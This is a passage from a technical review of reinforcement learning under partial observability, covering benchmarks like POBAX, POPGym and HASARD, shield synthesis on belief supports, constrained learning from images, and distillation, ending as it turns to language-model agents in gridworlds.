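- It does not know where it is.
- It sees positions without velocities, or the reverse.
- It does not know how its opponents will act.
- The layout changes between episodes.
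- It has to memorise a long random sequence.

They leave opponents to other benchmarks and exclude the random sequences because those test only memory. The labels on their own tasks cover five of the eight kinds. The tasks range from a simple corridor to simulated robots and Crafter, a game of survival and tool-making.

On these tasks, Tao and colleagues compared three learning algorithms with memory, all built on PPO. The first uses a recurrent network. The second adds to it a training signal called the λ-discrepancy, designed for partial observability. The third uses Transformer-XL, a network that processes a window of recent inputs and stores some results from before the window. For each task, they fixed the general settings, tuned the learning rate and a few others on three to ten random seeds (starting points for the random numbers), then reran the best settings with 30 seeds.

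All three algorithms improved on the observation-only agent and stayed below the agent with more information. Tao and colleagues present these results as learning curves with 95 per cent confidence intervals, but the size of the gap in one task can be calculated from its rules. In the T-Maze, the agent learns at the start of a corridor whether the reward at the far end will be up or down, and it has to remember this for ten cells. The correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong one a reward of −0.1. An agent that has forgotten can only guess, so it averages 1.95, or 49 per cent of the maximum. Because the agent is shown the reward's location at the start, perfect memory is as good as seeing the full state throughout, and the whole gap is due to forgetting.

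These results are weak evidence of how often hidden state matters in ordinary benchmarks, because Tao and colleagues chose tasks that have a gap. In Crafter, they created one by blanking out the part of the image that shows the agent's inventory. They also dropped the largest of three mazes because it was too difficult for all three algorithms.

The upper reference also varies from task to task. In Battleship it is a calculated strategy that keeps a belief about the ships, and in most other tasks it is a trained agent with more information. In RockSample, a rover must collect good rocks and avoid bad ones. It can check a rock from a distance with a sensor that is always right at the rock itself and right 75 per cent of the time at the greatest distance. The "perfect memory" view stores only the latest reading for each rock. If half the rocks are good, one "good" reading from the greatest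 distance means a 75 per cent chance that the rock is good, and two independent ones mean a 90 per cent chance, but both cases look the same in this view. An agent with its own memory could therefore outperform this reference. Tao and colleagues found that a recurrent network beat a memoryless one when both had this view. They attributed this to the recurrent network being better at learning the task in general, though it may also have been combining the readings.

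### When less information seems to help

Tao and colleagues also tested simulated walking robots, hiding either the velocities or the positions of their joints. In most cases, a recurrent agent with part of the information beat a memoryless agent with all of it, including on the Ant and Walker robots when the recurrent agent saw only positions.

The comparison changed both the information and the type of network, so it doesn't show that robots walk better with less information. In theory, memory is useless to an agent with the full state, so the recurrent network's advantage must lie in how well it learns. A fair test would run each type of network with both the masked input and the full state. When Tao and colleagues included two of these robot tasks in POBAX, they gave the full-state agent a recurrent network as well, because it performed better.

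Network width, the number of units in each layer, is another confounder. Tao and colleagues tried widths of 32, 64 and 256 on the Walker task with velocities only. Each increase in width improved performance, but the second helped less than the first. If the memory agent has a wider network than its reference, part of the measured benefit of memory comes from width.

A less obvious one is the number of copies of the environment that run in parallel. With POBAX's default settings, the agent collects 128 steps from every copy before each round of updates. In 10 million steps, 64 copies allow about 1,220 rounds, while 256 copies allow about 305 rounds, each with four times as much data. The total experience is the same, but in one of the mazes the agents generally did better with more copies. (Both of these tests used five seeds.)

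POBAX fixes width and the number of copies for each task, but other differences between the agents remain. On the T-Maze, Tao and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings for the λ-discrepancy algorithm and 24 for each of the others, which gives it a better chance of finding a good one. The agents with memory also received their last action as an input. In the image-based versions of the robot tasks, the memory agents received a single small image at each step, while the reference agent received 18 or 27 exact numbers. The performance gap between them therefore includes the difficulty of learning to interpret images. Comparing one image with several consecutive images would better isolate the effect of the missing velocities.

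Such results are hard to interpret without a reference point, as an earlier benchmark shows. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 types of network on 15 partially observable tasks, in more than 1,700 training runs. Recurrent networks did well on average, but a plain memoryless network scored highest in almost all the maze tasks, and memory hardly helped in Battleship.

Morad and colleagues plausibly explain the maze results by noting that an agent can explore a maze without memory by following the wall, and that a little randomness gets it out of loops. For Battleship, they suspect the cause is PPO, the only learning algorithm they used. Tao and colleagues instead attribute the results to untuned settings and differences in how people test. Their own PPO agents did benefit from memory in Battleship, which is evidence against PPO as the cause, but the POPGym version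 of the game differs from theirs in that the agent may fire at the same cell again and loses points if it does.

Morad and colleagues had no version of their Battleship that displayed past shots. Such a version could have shown whether memory helps in the game at all, or whether the agents had failed to learn to use it. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) makes this kind of comparison easier by providing a fully observable and a partially observable version of every game. All the games use the same format for observations and actions, so an experimenter can switch between versions without rebuilding the agent.

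### Good settings depend on the view

Matched tuning could mean giving every agent the same settings or the same number of attempts to find good ones. Barfuss and Mann (2021) give a good reason to choose equal attempts in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*. They calculate the average course of learning directly, so their results don't depend on the luck of individual runs.

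One of Barfuss and Mann's environments is a grid of 11 cells, with a reward of 1 in one corner and a penalty of 1 in the cell below it. The fully sighted learner observes which cell it is in, while the partly sighted one detects only whether there is a wall to its east or west. Neither has any memory. Barfuss and Mann varied the discount factor and what they call the intensity of choice, which is how strongly the learner favors the action that currently seems best.

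With full observability, a learner with a discount factor of 0.99 and little randomness in its choices quickly reached the best policy, which also avoided the penalty cell. A learner with a discount factor of 0.4 and more random choices earned less reward. Under partial observability, the second learner earned more than the first. Barfuss and Mann explain that when several cells give the same observation, the best memoryless policy often has to be random, and more exploration supplies some randomness. They add that rewards far in the future are a poor guide for a learner that does not know where it is.

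Even with good settings, the learner with partial observations earned about a tenth as much as the learner with full observations. Letting it also remember either the previous observation or the last action halved the difference and moved its best settings closer to those of the learner with full observations.

In a second, even simpler task, the learner moves between two places. It earns 1 for each switch and loses 1 for staying, and its sensor sometimes reports the wrong place.

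| Chance of a wrong reading | More random choice | More decisive choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | earns 1 after about 18 updates | earns 1 after 3 updates |
| 49% | earns 0.013 after about 600 updates | earns 0.02 after at most 250 updates |
| 50% | earns 0 after about 580 updates | loses about 1 per step and never settles |

With a useless sensor, the decisive learner goes left every time, gets stuck on the left and concludes that it should have gone right. It then goes right every time and gets stuck there. If it can remember its last action, it learns to alternate within two updates and earns the full reward, although its sensor is still useless. (The endless cycle is partly a product of the model, in which the learner gathers unlimited experience before each update and so gives the single reward for switching no weight. Barfuss and Mann would like to see what happens when the policy changes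 sooner.)

In this task, random choice is clearly better at 50 per cent noise and worse at 49 per cent. An experimenter who tuned the learner with perfect readings would pick the decisive setting, reuse it with the useless sensor and blame the whole collapse on hidden state, even though the setting caused much of it. Tuning separately for each view, with the same number of attempts each time, would avoid this mistake. These are tiny problems, and deep networks may react differently.

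Coarser observations can even speed up learning. In a third environment, where the agent harvests a resource that grows back, most versions that merged neighbouring stock levels made learning roughly 10 per cent faster. Most also led to a lower final reward, so a comparison that stops early might favour a version that earns less in the end.

### Wider and narrower views

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) mainly compare ordinary reinforcement learning with game-playing programs written by a coding agent, a language model that writes and edits software. The agent read a game's source code before writing a program to play it. In one set of tests, the researchers varied how far the players could see, in steps.

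The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for the ordinary learners. These were DQN in the grids and QMIX, an algorithm for teams, in StarCraft battles. In the grids, the narrow view is 5×5 cells, the usual view 7×7 and the wide view the whole grid. The corresponding sight radii in StarCraft are 5, 9 and 15.

| Task | Narrow | Usual | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with moving obstacles | 87.3 | 90.7 | 4.7 |
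| Grid that requires remembering a cue | 49.3 | 22.0 | 40.0 |
| StarCraft, 3 units against 5 | 83.7 | 69.8 | 66.0 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines against 9 | 95.3 | 94.8 | 96.7 |
| StarCraft, 8 mixed units against 9 | 31.0 | 6.3 | 21.7 |

In the first row, the agent sees all the obstacles and almost always fails, but the whole-grid view also uses different coordinates. The usual view keeps the agent in the same place in the picture, so an obstacle straight ahead always appears at the same point. The whole-grid view is a fixed map, so the same situation looks different from every cell and the agent has to locate itself first.

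Results from the written programs also suggest that the problem was the format, which the learners could not simply rewrite. The programs succeeded in every episode with the usual view. When they were run unchanged with the whole grid, they succeeded in 0 to 11 per cent of episodes, depending on the task. The coding agent then revised each program once, without any new play, and they all returned to 100 per cent.

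The StarCraft tests are cleaner because Zhang and colleagues kept the observation format and left the entries for units out of sight empty. At the shortest sight radius, 5, agents still get some information about enemies they cannot see, because units can shoot at a distance of 6 and the list of legal moves shows which enemies are in range. But each figure comes from only three training runs. In the last row, the narrow view has a mean of 31.0 and a standard deviation of 53.7, which is possible only if one run won 93 per cent of its battles and the other two won none. Results like these cannot show whether the narrow view helped or one run was lucky.

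In experiments on BabyAI, a set of grids in which the agent follows written instructions, the learners trained on the same 2,000 recordings of expert play with every view, and cells outside a smaller view were marked as unseen. One task gave the agent a sequence of instructions. With the 7×7 view, two methods for learning from recordings, BEAR and IQL, had similar success rates of 56.7 and 53.3 per cent of episodes. With a 3×3 view, IQL fell only to 47.0 per cent, while BEAR fell to 26.0 and dropped from second place to last among the six learners. Decision Transformer ranked first with every view, succeeding in 70.3 per cent of episodes with the widest and 73.3 per cent with the narrowest.

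A ranking from a wide view may be reliable at the top and wrong further down, at least on this task. A narrower view can also affect an agent without changing its success rate. The program written for this task succeeded in every episode with both views, but its average episode took 60 steps with the 7×7 view and 136 with the 3×3 view. In a world with hazards, it would be exposed to them for more than twice as long.

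Zhang and colleagues also test whether a method still works if the agent trains with the narrower view, as in BabyAI, and whether a finished agent copes when its view shrinks, as with the unchanged programs. In the battle with mixed units, the program won every time at a radius of 9 but only 5.7 per cent of the time at 5, or 34 per cent after a revision. The second kind of test is the relevant one for a robot whose camera gets dirty, and retraining the robot with a dirty camera would not show how it copes with the change.

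### A protocol for a safety benchmark

None of these experiments counts safety violations. Crafter deducts a little reward for injuries, and the grid of Barfuss and Mann has a penalty cell, but in both cases the harm disappears into the total reward. A safety benchmark would have to add it to the design. Applied to the gremlins in Safety Gym, the views might be these:

| View | What the agent receives about the gremlins | What the gap to the row above measures |
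|---|---|---|
| Present | the current lidar reading | |
| Recorded | also the last several readings, with the robot's own movements | the cost of forgetting |
| Exact | the position and velocity of every gremlin | the cost of what the lidar leaves out |

The graded views follow Tao and colleagues. The recorded view only approximates perfect memory, because the exact version would be a belief over all the gremlins' positions and velocities, which is hard to compute. All three views should have the same input format, with missing entries marked as missing, and the designer should check for leaks such as lists of legal moves. This requirement is inferred from the trouble with the whole-grid view, and POPGym Arcade shows that it is practical.

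Each safety method then trains both a memoryless and a recurrent network in every view. Tao and colleagues recommend using the same network width and number of parallel copies for all algorithms in an environment. Barfuss and Mann's results suggest also tuning each combination separately, with equal numbers of attempts. Four methods, three views, two networks and 30 seeds require 720 final runs. Testing 20 settings per combination, with three seeds each, would add 1,440. The number of runs is one practical argument for small environments.

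Safety also changes how one should choose settings. Tao and colleagues pick those with the highest return over the course of training, which in a safety benchmark would favour agents that act unsafely to raise their return. A better rule, though this is again an inference, is to discard settings whose agents exceed the cost limit and choose those with the highest return among the rest.

The results should report violations during training, violations by the finished policy, and return separately. Safety Gym already separates cost from return. The two kinds of violation need separate figures because hidden state can affect them very differently. In the combination lock, an agent that could not see its mistakes might make hundreds of thousands of them before it found a policy that makes none. Counting violations per step as well as per episode would also help, because agents with narrow views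 may take longer to finish an episode.

Detecting rare accidents takes many test episodes. The best policy in the hidden-hazard example has a violation in 0.27 per cent of episodes. In a test of 100 episodes, a common number, the policy would have no violations about three times out of four and would look as safe as the full-state agent. It takes about 1,100 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of observing at least one violation.

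The last step is to rank the methods in each view by violations, rank those within the violation limit by return, and check whether either order changes by more than the variation between seeds. If the order holds, researchers can keep comparing methods with full sight, which takes fewer resources, although harm may still be much higher when the view is limited. If it changes, they can't use the full-sight ranking to choose a method for limited views. Zhang and colleagues' results show that such changes occur for success rates. It is reasonable to guess that they also occur for violations, but these experiments provide no evidence on that. A separate test should narrow the view of trained agents without retraining them.

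The best-known safety benchmarks do not do all of this. The published experiments with AI Safety Gridworlds use one view per environment. Safety Gym's published scores come from a single kind of sensor, and HASARD's difficulty levels change the tasks themselves. Zaccaria and colleagues' 7×7 grid is perhaps the closest match, but their two upper references were planners that knew the rules, and they did not compare different safety methods. A lesser-known benchmark may already combine all these steps.

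## Safe-learning methods tested with hidden state

Experiments that vary only what the agent can observe have mostly measured return. Trials of safe-learning methods count accidents but seldom isolate the effect of limited observation. In all of these trials, only the agent lacks information. Many of the methods were first designed for agents that always know the current state, so they need a substitute when the state is hidden. A shield can use the set of states the agent may be in. An agent that learns from images can use a learned summary of the past. A designer with a simulator can use the true state during training and withdraw it later.

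### Shields built on belief support

When the state is fully observable, a shield is a table of allowed actions for each state. In the corridor, it would block south and north in cell 2. South leads into the hazard, and north can too, because a failed move takes the agent in the opposite direction. The shield would allow every action in the other cells.

An agent that does not know its cell cannot use this table. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use a table of belief supports instead. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the belief support $B$ becomes

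$$B' = \{\, s' : O(s',a,o) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ T(s,a,s') > 0 \ \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}$$

A state is on the new list if the agent could have reached it and could have observed $o$ there. This is the belief update without the probabilities. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy can still avoid the bad states with certainty. In the experiments, that policy must also reach the goal with probability 1, so the shield also blocks actions that lead to dead ends.

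If the agent starts in one of the three plain cells, its belief support is {1, 2, 4}, and the shield allows only east and west. Once the agent sees the star, the support shrinks to {3}. A step east followed by the observation "plain" gives {2, 4}, so the shield still blocks south. Another step east followed by "plain" gives {1, 4}, and the shield now allows south. The agent gets the same risk-free route as it would with a full belief, although the shield has no information about how often moves fail.

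This works because the rule allows no risk. If two beliefs have the same support, either both can satisfy the rule or neither can. The designer therefore has to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the rule only forbids bad states, the model must include every real transition. It may also include transitions that never happen, but this makes the shield more cautious than necessary. (One sentence in the paper states this condition backwards, but the theorem after it is correct.) If the agent also has to reach a goal, the model must include exactly the real transitions, because otherwise the shield could allow actions that depend on a route that does not exist.

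The shield becomes more restrictive as uncertainty grows, because each state added to the belief support can only remove actions. An unlikely state restricts the agent as much as a likely one. If the agent starts in an unknown plain cell, goes east ten times and observes "plain" each time, the probability that it is in cell 2 is about 1 in 6,000, but the shield still blocks south. In the hidden-hazard example, the belief support always includes the hazard, so a shield would never allow the short route.

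### Violations with and without a shield

Carr and colleagues tested shields in six small grid environments.

| Environment | Task | What the agent does not know | States | Seconds to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | cross a maze with traps | where it starts and how far each move takes it | 37 | 2 |
| Refuel | cross a grid without a collision or an empty tank | its exact position and fuel level | 270 | 6 |
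| Rocks | collect a good rock and deliver it | which rocks are dangerous, until it samples them from an adjacent cell | 331 | 19 |
| Evade | reach a door before a faster robot catches it | where the robot is when it is far away, unless the agent stops to scan | 4,232 | 142 |
| Intercept | catch a robot before it leaves the grid | where the robot is, except nearby or in a central corridor | 4,705 | 116 |
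| Avoid | reach a goal past patrolling robots | the robots' exact positions and speeds | 5,976 | 167 |

In the worst case, computing a shield like this takes exponential time. Even 37 states allow about 137 billion belief supports. Computing the shields above took seconds or minutes because a logic solver can do it without listing every belief support.

The experiments used five algorithms to train agents: DQN, its variant DDQN, PPO, SAC with a recurrent network, and REINFORCE. The violation counts are for REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes an action more likely if the episodes that contained it went well. In two of the settings, the agent trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes, and then the shield was removed, either suddenly or gradually.

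| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The counts are averages over the six environments. An episode can have at most one violation, so without a shield the agent broke the rule in about 63 per cent of its 5,000 training episodes.

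While the shield is on, the agent never tries a forbidden action, so it never learns what one leads to. If the shield is removed suddenly, the agent has to learn this through accidents. With gradual removal, the probability that the shield applies falls from 1 to 0, so the agent receives an occasional penalty while the shield still prevents most accidents. The remaining shielding partly explains the low count during training, but the five violations afterwards are also far below 502. Carr and colleagues write in their abstract that agents "remain safe" after early training with a shield. By their own counts, this is only roughly true after gradual removal and false after sudden removal.

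Without a shield, knowing the belief support helped the agents learn but did not keep them safe. In one situation in Obstacle, an unshielded DQN agent estimated the value of going south at 784 and of going west at 733. South was better in most of the places where the agent might be, so it went south, and two steps later it hit a trap and lost 1,000 points. In another test in Obstacle, the unshielded agent received the observation, the belief support and the list of actions that the shield would allow. It still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation, because it was free to ignore the list.

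With full observability, REINFORCE quickly learned the optimal policy in every environment, even without a shield, so hidden state was a large part of the difficulty. The comparison covers only reward, not how many accidents these agents had while learning.

Shields often speed up learning too, because episodes no longer end early in an accident. In Obstacle, an agent that acts at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it cannot crash, and it reaches the goal after about 47 steps. The benefit was small in Evade, where random actions reached the door about 1 per cent of the time without a shield and 8 per cent with one. Most of the collisions that the shield prevents there are very unlikely, so the unshielded agent seldom collided when it took those risks.

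In Refuel, a shield can lower the return. The agent needs some luck with its moves to reach the goal before it runs out of fuel, and the shield makes it turn back and recharge whenever it might get stranded. When episodes were very short, the shielded agent never reached the goal, while the unshielded one took the risk and often got there in under 13 steps. With longer episodes, the shielded agent had time for several attempts, and the difference faded.

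### Shields in parts

Computing one shield for a whole environment soon takes too long as the environment grows. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so its shield can check whether leaving is safe. Each shield checks only the states in its own part that the agent might be in, and the agent may take an action only if all the shields allow it.

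| Environment | States | One shield | Shields in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6×6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10×10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Evade, 8×8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, 10×10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16×16 | 49,235 | over 100,000 s | 4,601 s |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu report that the divided method can handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than a single shield can, but the state counts they list support a smaller figure. Among environments of known size, the largest that the divided method handled has about five times as many states as the largest that a single shield handled. They also used the divided method to solve a 16×16 version of Evade, whose states took too long to count.

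The divided shields prevented all violations, both during and after training. Agents with these shields reached the goal in 75 per cent of training runs, compared with 90 per cent for a single shield and 25 per cent for no shield. After training, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded 95 per cent of the time and the unshielded agent 40 per cent. (The violation counts without a shield, 3,153 and 1,023, are identical to those in the earlier paper, so they are probably the same data and not a replication.)

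The safety proof for the divided shields shows that no allowed action leads to a bad state, but not that an allowed action always exists. If the agent might be in either of two quarters, and the shield for one allows only north while the shield for the other allows only south, the agent has no permitted move. The high success rates suggest that this was rare in the environments tested, where the researchers chose the divisions by hand.

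### Constrained learning from images

Nobody can list the possible states and transitions of most environments that an agent sees through a camera. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduces Safe SLAC, a method in which a neural network learns a substitute for the state. The network condenses past images and actions into a vector of numbers called a latent state, and is trained to predict the next image, the reward and the cost from this vector. To predict them well, the network must keep useful information in the vector about things that are no longer in the picture.

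Two more networks, called critics, estimate the future reward and future cost of each action in a given latent state. The policy learns to maximize the estimated reward minus an adjustable weight times the estimated cost, as in a constrained MDP. The latent state serves as a belief, but unlike with a belief support, no theorem guarantees that it retains every dangerous possibility.

The safety critic's cost estimates were so biased that the agents could not learn safe policies when those estimates also set the weight. Hogewind and colleagues attribute the bias partly to how much of the state was hidden, and they set the weight from the actual cost of each training episode instead.

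Safe SLAC was tested on six Safety Gym tasks, using images from the robot's own camera and a cost limit of 25 per episode. With three random seeds per task, the finished policies stayed within the limit on every task except one with a four-legged robot, where the agent earned a high return but slightly exceeded the limit. Tripling the speed at which the weight on cost changed lowered both the cost and the return, so the result depended on a setting that had to be tuned.

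Relying on a camera hurt the agent most clearly in the task of pushing a box to a goal, where the box blocks the camera as the robot pushes it. The agent stayed safe but made little progress, as did LAMBDA, an earlier method that also learns from images. Older algorithms that used Safety Gym's lidar and other sensors scored much higher on this task. Hogewind and colleagues blame the blocked view, which is plausible, but the algorithms also differed.

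The reported costs come from separate evaluation episodes. Before the policy starts to learn, Safe SLAC takes 60,000 steps with random actions to collect data for its network, and nothing protects the robot during that time. On a real robot, this phase might be the most dangerous.

### Returns and costs in HASARD

HASARD, the Doom benchmark in which the agent has a 90-degree view, tests constrained learning from images on a larger scale. Tomilin and colleagues designed six tasks, each with three levels of difficulty:

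- In Armament Burden, the agent delivers weapons and should not carry too many at once.
- In Volcanic Venture, it jumps between platforms to collect items and should stay off the lava.
- In Remedy Rush, it collects health items and should leave the harmful ones.
- In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving enemies and should spare bystanders.
- In Precipice Plunge, it descends into a cave and should avoid long falls.
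- In Detonator's Dilemma, it blows up barrels and should not hurt bystanders or itself.

The six baselines are all versions of PPO. Plain PPO ignores costs. PPOCost subtracts them from the reward, and PPOLag adjusts a weight on them, much as Safe SLAC does. PPOPID adjusts the weight with a PID controller. PPOSauté adds safety information to the agent's input, and P3O adds a penalty term to the training objective. Every agent has a recurrent network, which gives it some memory. Each agent trained for 500 million steps on each task and level, with five random seeds.

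The table gives return, then cost, for PPO and for PPOPID, which kept closest to the limits overall. The limits are inferred from the range of budgets Tomilin and colleagues tried in a separate test.

| Task | Cost limit | PPO, level 1 | PPOPID, level 1 | PPO, level 3 | PPOPID, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 9.68 / 109.30 | 8.99 / 49.79 | 1.99 / 118.22 | 2.78 / 33.89 |
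| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 51.64 / 172.93 | 45.23 / 50.53 | 42.20 / 347.77 | 25.80 / 49.02 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 50.78 / 52.44 | 38.19 / 4.90 | 53.16 / 68.27 | 13.51 / 5.14 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 78.61 / 41.06 | 43.27 / 5.03 | 34.86 / 84.44 | 14.51 / 4.97 |
| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 243.42 / 475.62 | 231.53 / 43.91 | 487.17 / 894.22 | 54.02 / 49.57 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 29.67 / 14.28 | 26.51 / 5.25 | 49.36 / 23.72 | 20.49 / 4.87 |

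PPOPID's average cost was never more than 5 per cent above the limit. At level 1, it earned between 55 and 95 per cent of PPO's return. At level 3, it earned only 11 to 61 per cent in five tasks, but it earned more than PPO in Armament Burden. The other methods were less reliable. P3O often earned more than PPOPID but had a cost of 429 in Precipice Plunge at level 3. PPOCost did very well in Precipice Plunge at level 1, with a return of 237.72 and a cost of 0.69, but it learned to do almost nothing in Remedy Rush at levels 2 and 3.

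Some of the higher levels hide more from the agent, but they also change other things, so the fall in return from level 1 to level 3 can't be used to measure the effect of reduced visibility. In Armament Burden, the agent can see the whole map at level 1, and obstacles block its view from level 2 on, but level 3 also adds acid pits and worthless items that weigh the agent down. In Remedy Rush, the lights go out at intervals from level 2 on, but the number of health vials also falls from 30 to 10 over the three levels, and the number of harmful items rises from 40 to 80. Plain PPO's return in Remedy Rush rose from 50.78 at level 1 to 61.94 at level 2, despite the darkness.

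Tomilin and colleagues changed only the agent's input in two smaller tests. In Armament Burden at level 2, they replaced the picture with one that gave every type of object its own colour, and PPOPID's return rose by 21 per cent at a similar cost. In Precipice Plunge at level 2, they added the distance to every visible point, and plain PPO's return rose by 34 per cent. Both changes made the picture easier to interpret, but neither revealed anything behind the agent or round a corner. Since PPO ignores costs, the second test provides little evidence about safety.

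Stricter rules had a larger effect. In a version where a single violation could end the episode or erase the agent's progress, PPOLag earned almost no reward in five of the six tasks at level 1. It learned a useful policy only in Precipice Plunge, with a return of 194.4. A shield can enforce such a rule from the first step, but it needs a model of what can happen, and these agents had to learn about the danger from the penalties.

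### Using the full state only in training

A robot in a simulator can access everything the simulator tracks, even if it will later have only a camera. One way to use this access is distillation, which trains an expert on the full state and then trains a student with partial observations to copy it. This splits a hard problem in two, because the expert learns what to do and the student only has to infer from its observations what the expert would do.

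The hidden-hazard example shows how this can fail. The expert never looks, and it takes the short route only when that route is clear, which is half of episodes. A student that copies these frequencies without looking also takes the short route in half of episodes, but regardless of whether it is clear. It therefore enters the hazard in 25 per cent of episodes and earns 14 on average. An agent that always took the long route would earn 30 with no violations.

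The imitation gap is the loss that comes from copying an expert who knows more than the student. More demonstrations would not reduce it here, because the student already matches the expert as closely as its information allows. Letting the student act and having the expert correct it would not help either, because the expert would never tell it to look.

Distillation can work well if the agent receives readings without having to ask for them. Suppose the student gets one free reading before it chooses a route, and then takes each route as often as the expert does after that kind of reading. It takes the short route 85 per cent of the time after "safe" and 15 per cent after "warning". It earns 25.8 and commits violations in 12.75 per cent of episodes. With five free readings, it earns 35.8 and commits violations in 2.3 per cent. The more clearly the observations reveal the state, the less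 the student loses by copying an expert who could see it.

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) compare distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning from observations in *To Distill or Decide?*, using a theoretical model and simulated walking robots. They find that the better choice depends largely on how random the hidden dynamics are. When the state changes predictably, the student can combine successive observations to work out what the expert would have seen. Random changes make older observations less useful, so learning directly from observations works better. This is nearly the opposite of the condition for a short memory window to work, where random changes help by making old errors fade.

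They also find that the optimal expert is not always the best one to copy. In the hidden-hazard example, for instance, a cautious expert that always takes the long route earns 30 with full sight, 8 points less than the optimal expert. But a student can copy the cautious expert perfectly without looking, so it also earns 30, compared with 14 for a student of the optimal expert.

Another approach uses an asymmetric critic, a network that receives the full state and estimates future return during training. The policy receives only observations, and the designer discards the critic after training. In principle, this avoids the imitation gap, because the policy learns from its own rewards and can discover that gathering information increases them.

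The critic needs the history as well as the state, however. Suppose it receives only the state, and training judges each action by the immediate reward plus the change in the critic's estimate. A look subtracts 1 point and leaves the hazard as it was, so the estimate $V(s)$ does not change:

$$-1 + V(s) - V(s) = -1$$

To a critic that sees only the state, looking always appears to lose a point, however useful the reading is. A critic that also receives the readings can give a clear route a higher value after the agent has read "safe", because the agent is then more likely to take that route. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) proves the general result that a critic with only the state can bias the policy's training, while one with both the state and the history does not introduce this bias.

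In guided observability, the policy starts with the full state and gradually loses access to it. *Reinforcement Learning using Guided Observability* (Weigand, Klink and colleagues, 2021) reports that this improved performance in standard POMDPs and simulated robot tasks, and that it was also used to teach a real robot arm to catch a ball in a cup. By the end, the agent is learning from its own rewards with the observations it will really have, so it is not tied to the expert's habits. But in the hidden-hazard problem, an agent that could see the full state early on would have no reason to look for the hazard, and it might almost have stopped trying to look by the time it needed to, so the designer would have to keep some exploration going.

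Gradually removing a shield follows the same idea, since the agent gets used to the loss while it still has some help. In a rough parallel from HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOPID on each level of Remedy Rush in turn for 100 million steps, so that the agent first learned with the lights on. Its return at level 3 was 18.82, compared with 6.65 for an agent trained only on that level for all 300 million steps, and both stayed within the cost limit. The levels differ in more than light, so better sight early on may explain only part of this gain.

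The main safety advantage of these methods is that the agent's accidents can happen in the simulator. None of the methods limits violations by itself. A designer could give a safety critic the full state during training, which might reduce the kind of bias that Hogewind and colleagues found, but the agent would still have to recognise danger from its observations once deployed.

### Guarantees and measured rates

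A shield's guarantee of zero violations depends on its model. Suppose the designer of a shield for the corridor assumes that moves never fail. After the star and one step east, the shield computes the belief support as {4} and allows south. But the agent may actually have slipped into cell 2, so moving south carries the same 9 per cent risk as it does without a shield, even though the shield's proof contains no error.

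The agent may get evidence of the mistake, but in this case the shield permits the dangerous move before that evidence can arrive. If the agent had slipped and then gone east again, it would usually have seen the star, which is impossible under the designer's model. The belief support would then have been empty, and the system could have stopped and raised an alarm.

Measuring a violation rate does not require a list of possible transitions, and the result covers the whole system, including errors in the learned latent state. If an agent has no violations in 5,000 independent test episodes, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 0.06 per cent, but only under the test conditions. In a simulator, the measured rate also depends on a model. The requirements on this model are in one respect stricter than those on a shield's, because it must reproduce how often events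 occur, not just which events are possible. An average cost like PPOPID's is weaker still as evidence of safety, since many good episodes can offset a few very bad ones.

Currently, the size of the problem often determines whether a shield can be used. The shields described here cover grids with up to tens of thousands of states, or somewhat more, while a Doom level has too many states to list. Where a shield is feasible, it is still worth counting violations with the shield on, because even one would prove that the model, or the program that applies it, is wrong.

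## Language-model agents in partly hidden environments

The agents in the earlier sections mostly learned one task by trial and error, often over millions of steps. A language-model agent starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text. It receives a text description of its situation, replies with an action and receives the result as text. Researchers often test such agents on grids and print the whole grid in the prompt. In ordinary use, though, the agents work through file listings, browser windows and the output of software tools, which show only a small part of the state. A directory listing, for example, shows the names of the files but not which of them another program needs, so an agent has to find that out before it can delete files safely.

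Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey, accordingly define the environment of a language-model agent as a POMDP, and their examples of observations include web pages and the results of running code. Much of the agent's history is often in the prompt, so the agent has the material for working out a belief, but it may not use it. (In this section only the agent lacks information. A person who judges an agent by its logs has the separate problem that Lang and colleagues study.)

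### A grid with and without fog

Arghal and colleagues ran most of their experiments with the whole grid visible. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on grids of five sizes and six wall densities, from an open floor to a maze without loops. For each of the 30 combinations, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. A run ended when the model reached the goal or had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path required.

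Walls made the task much harder. Averaged over the grid sizes, 100 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on open floors, but only 66.6 per cent were optimal in the mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. But on grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent).

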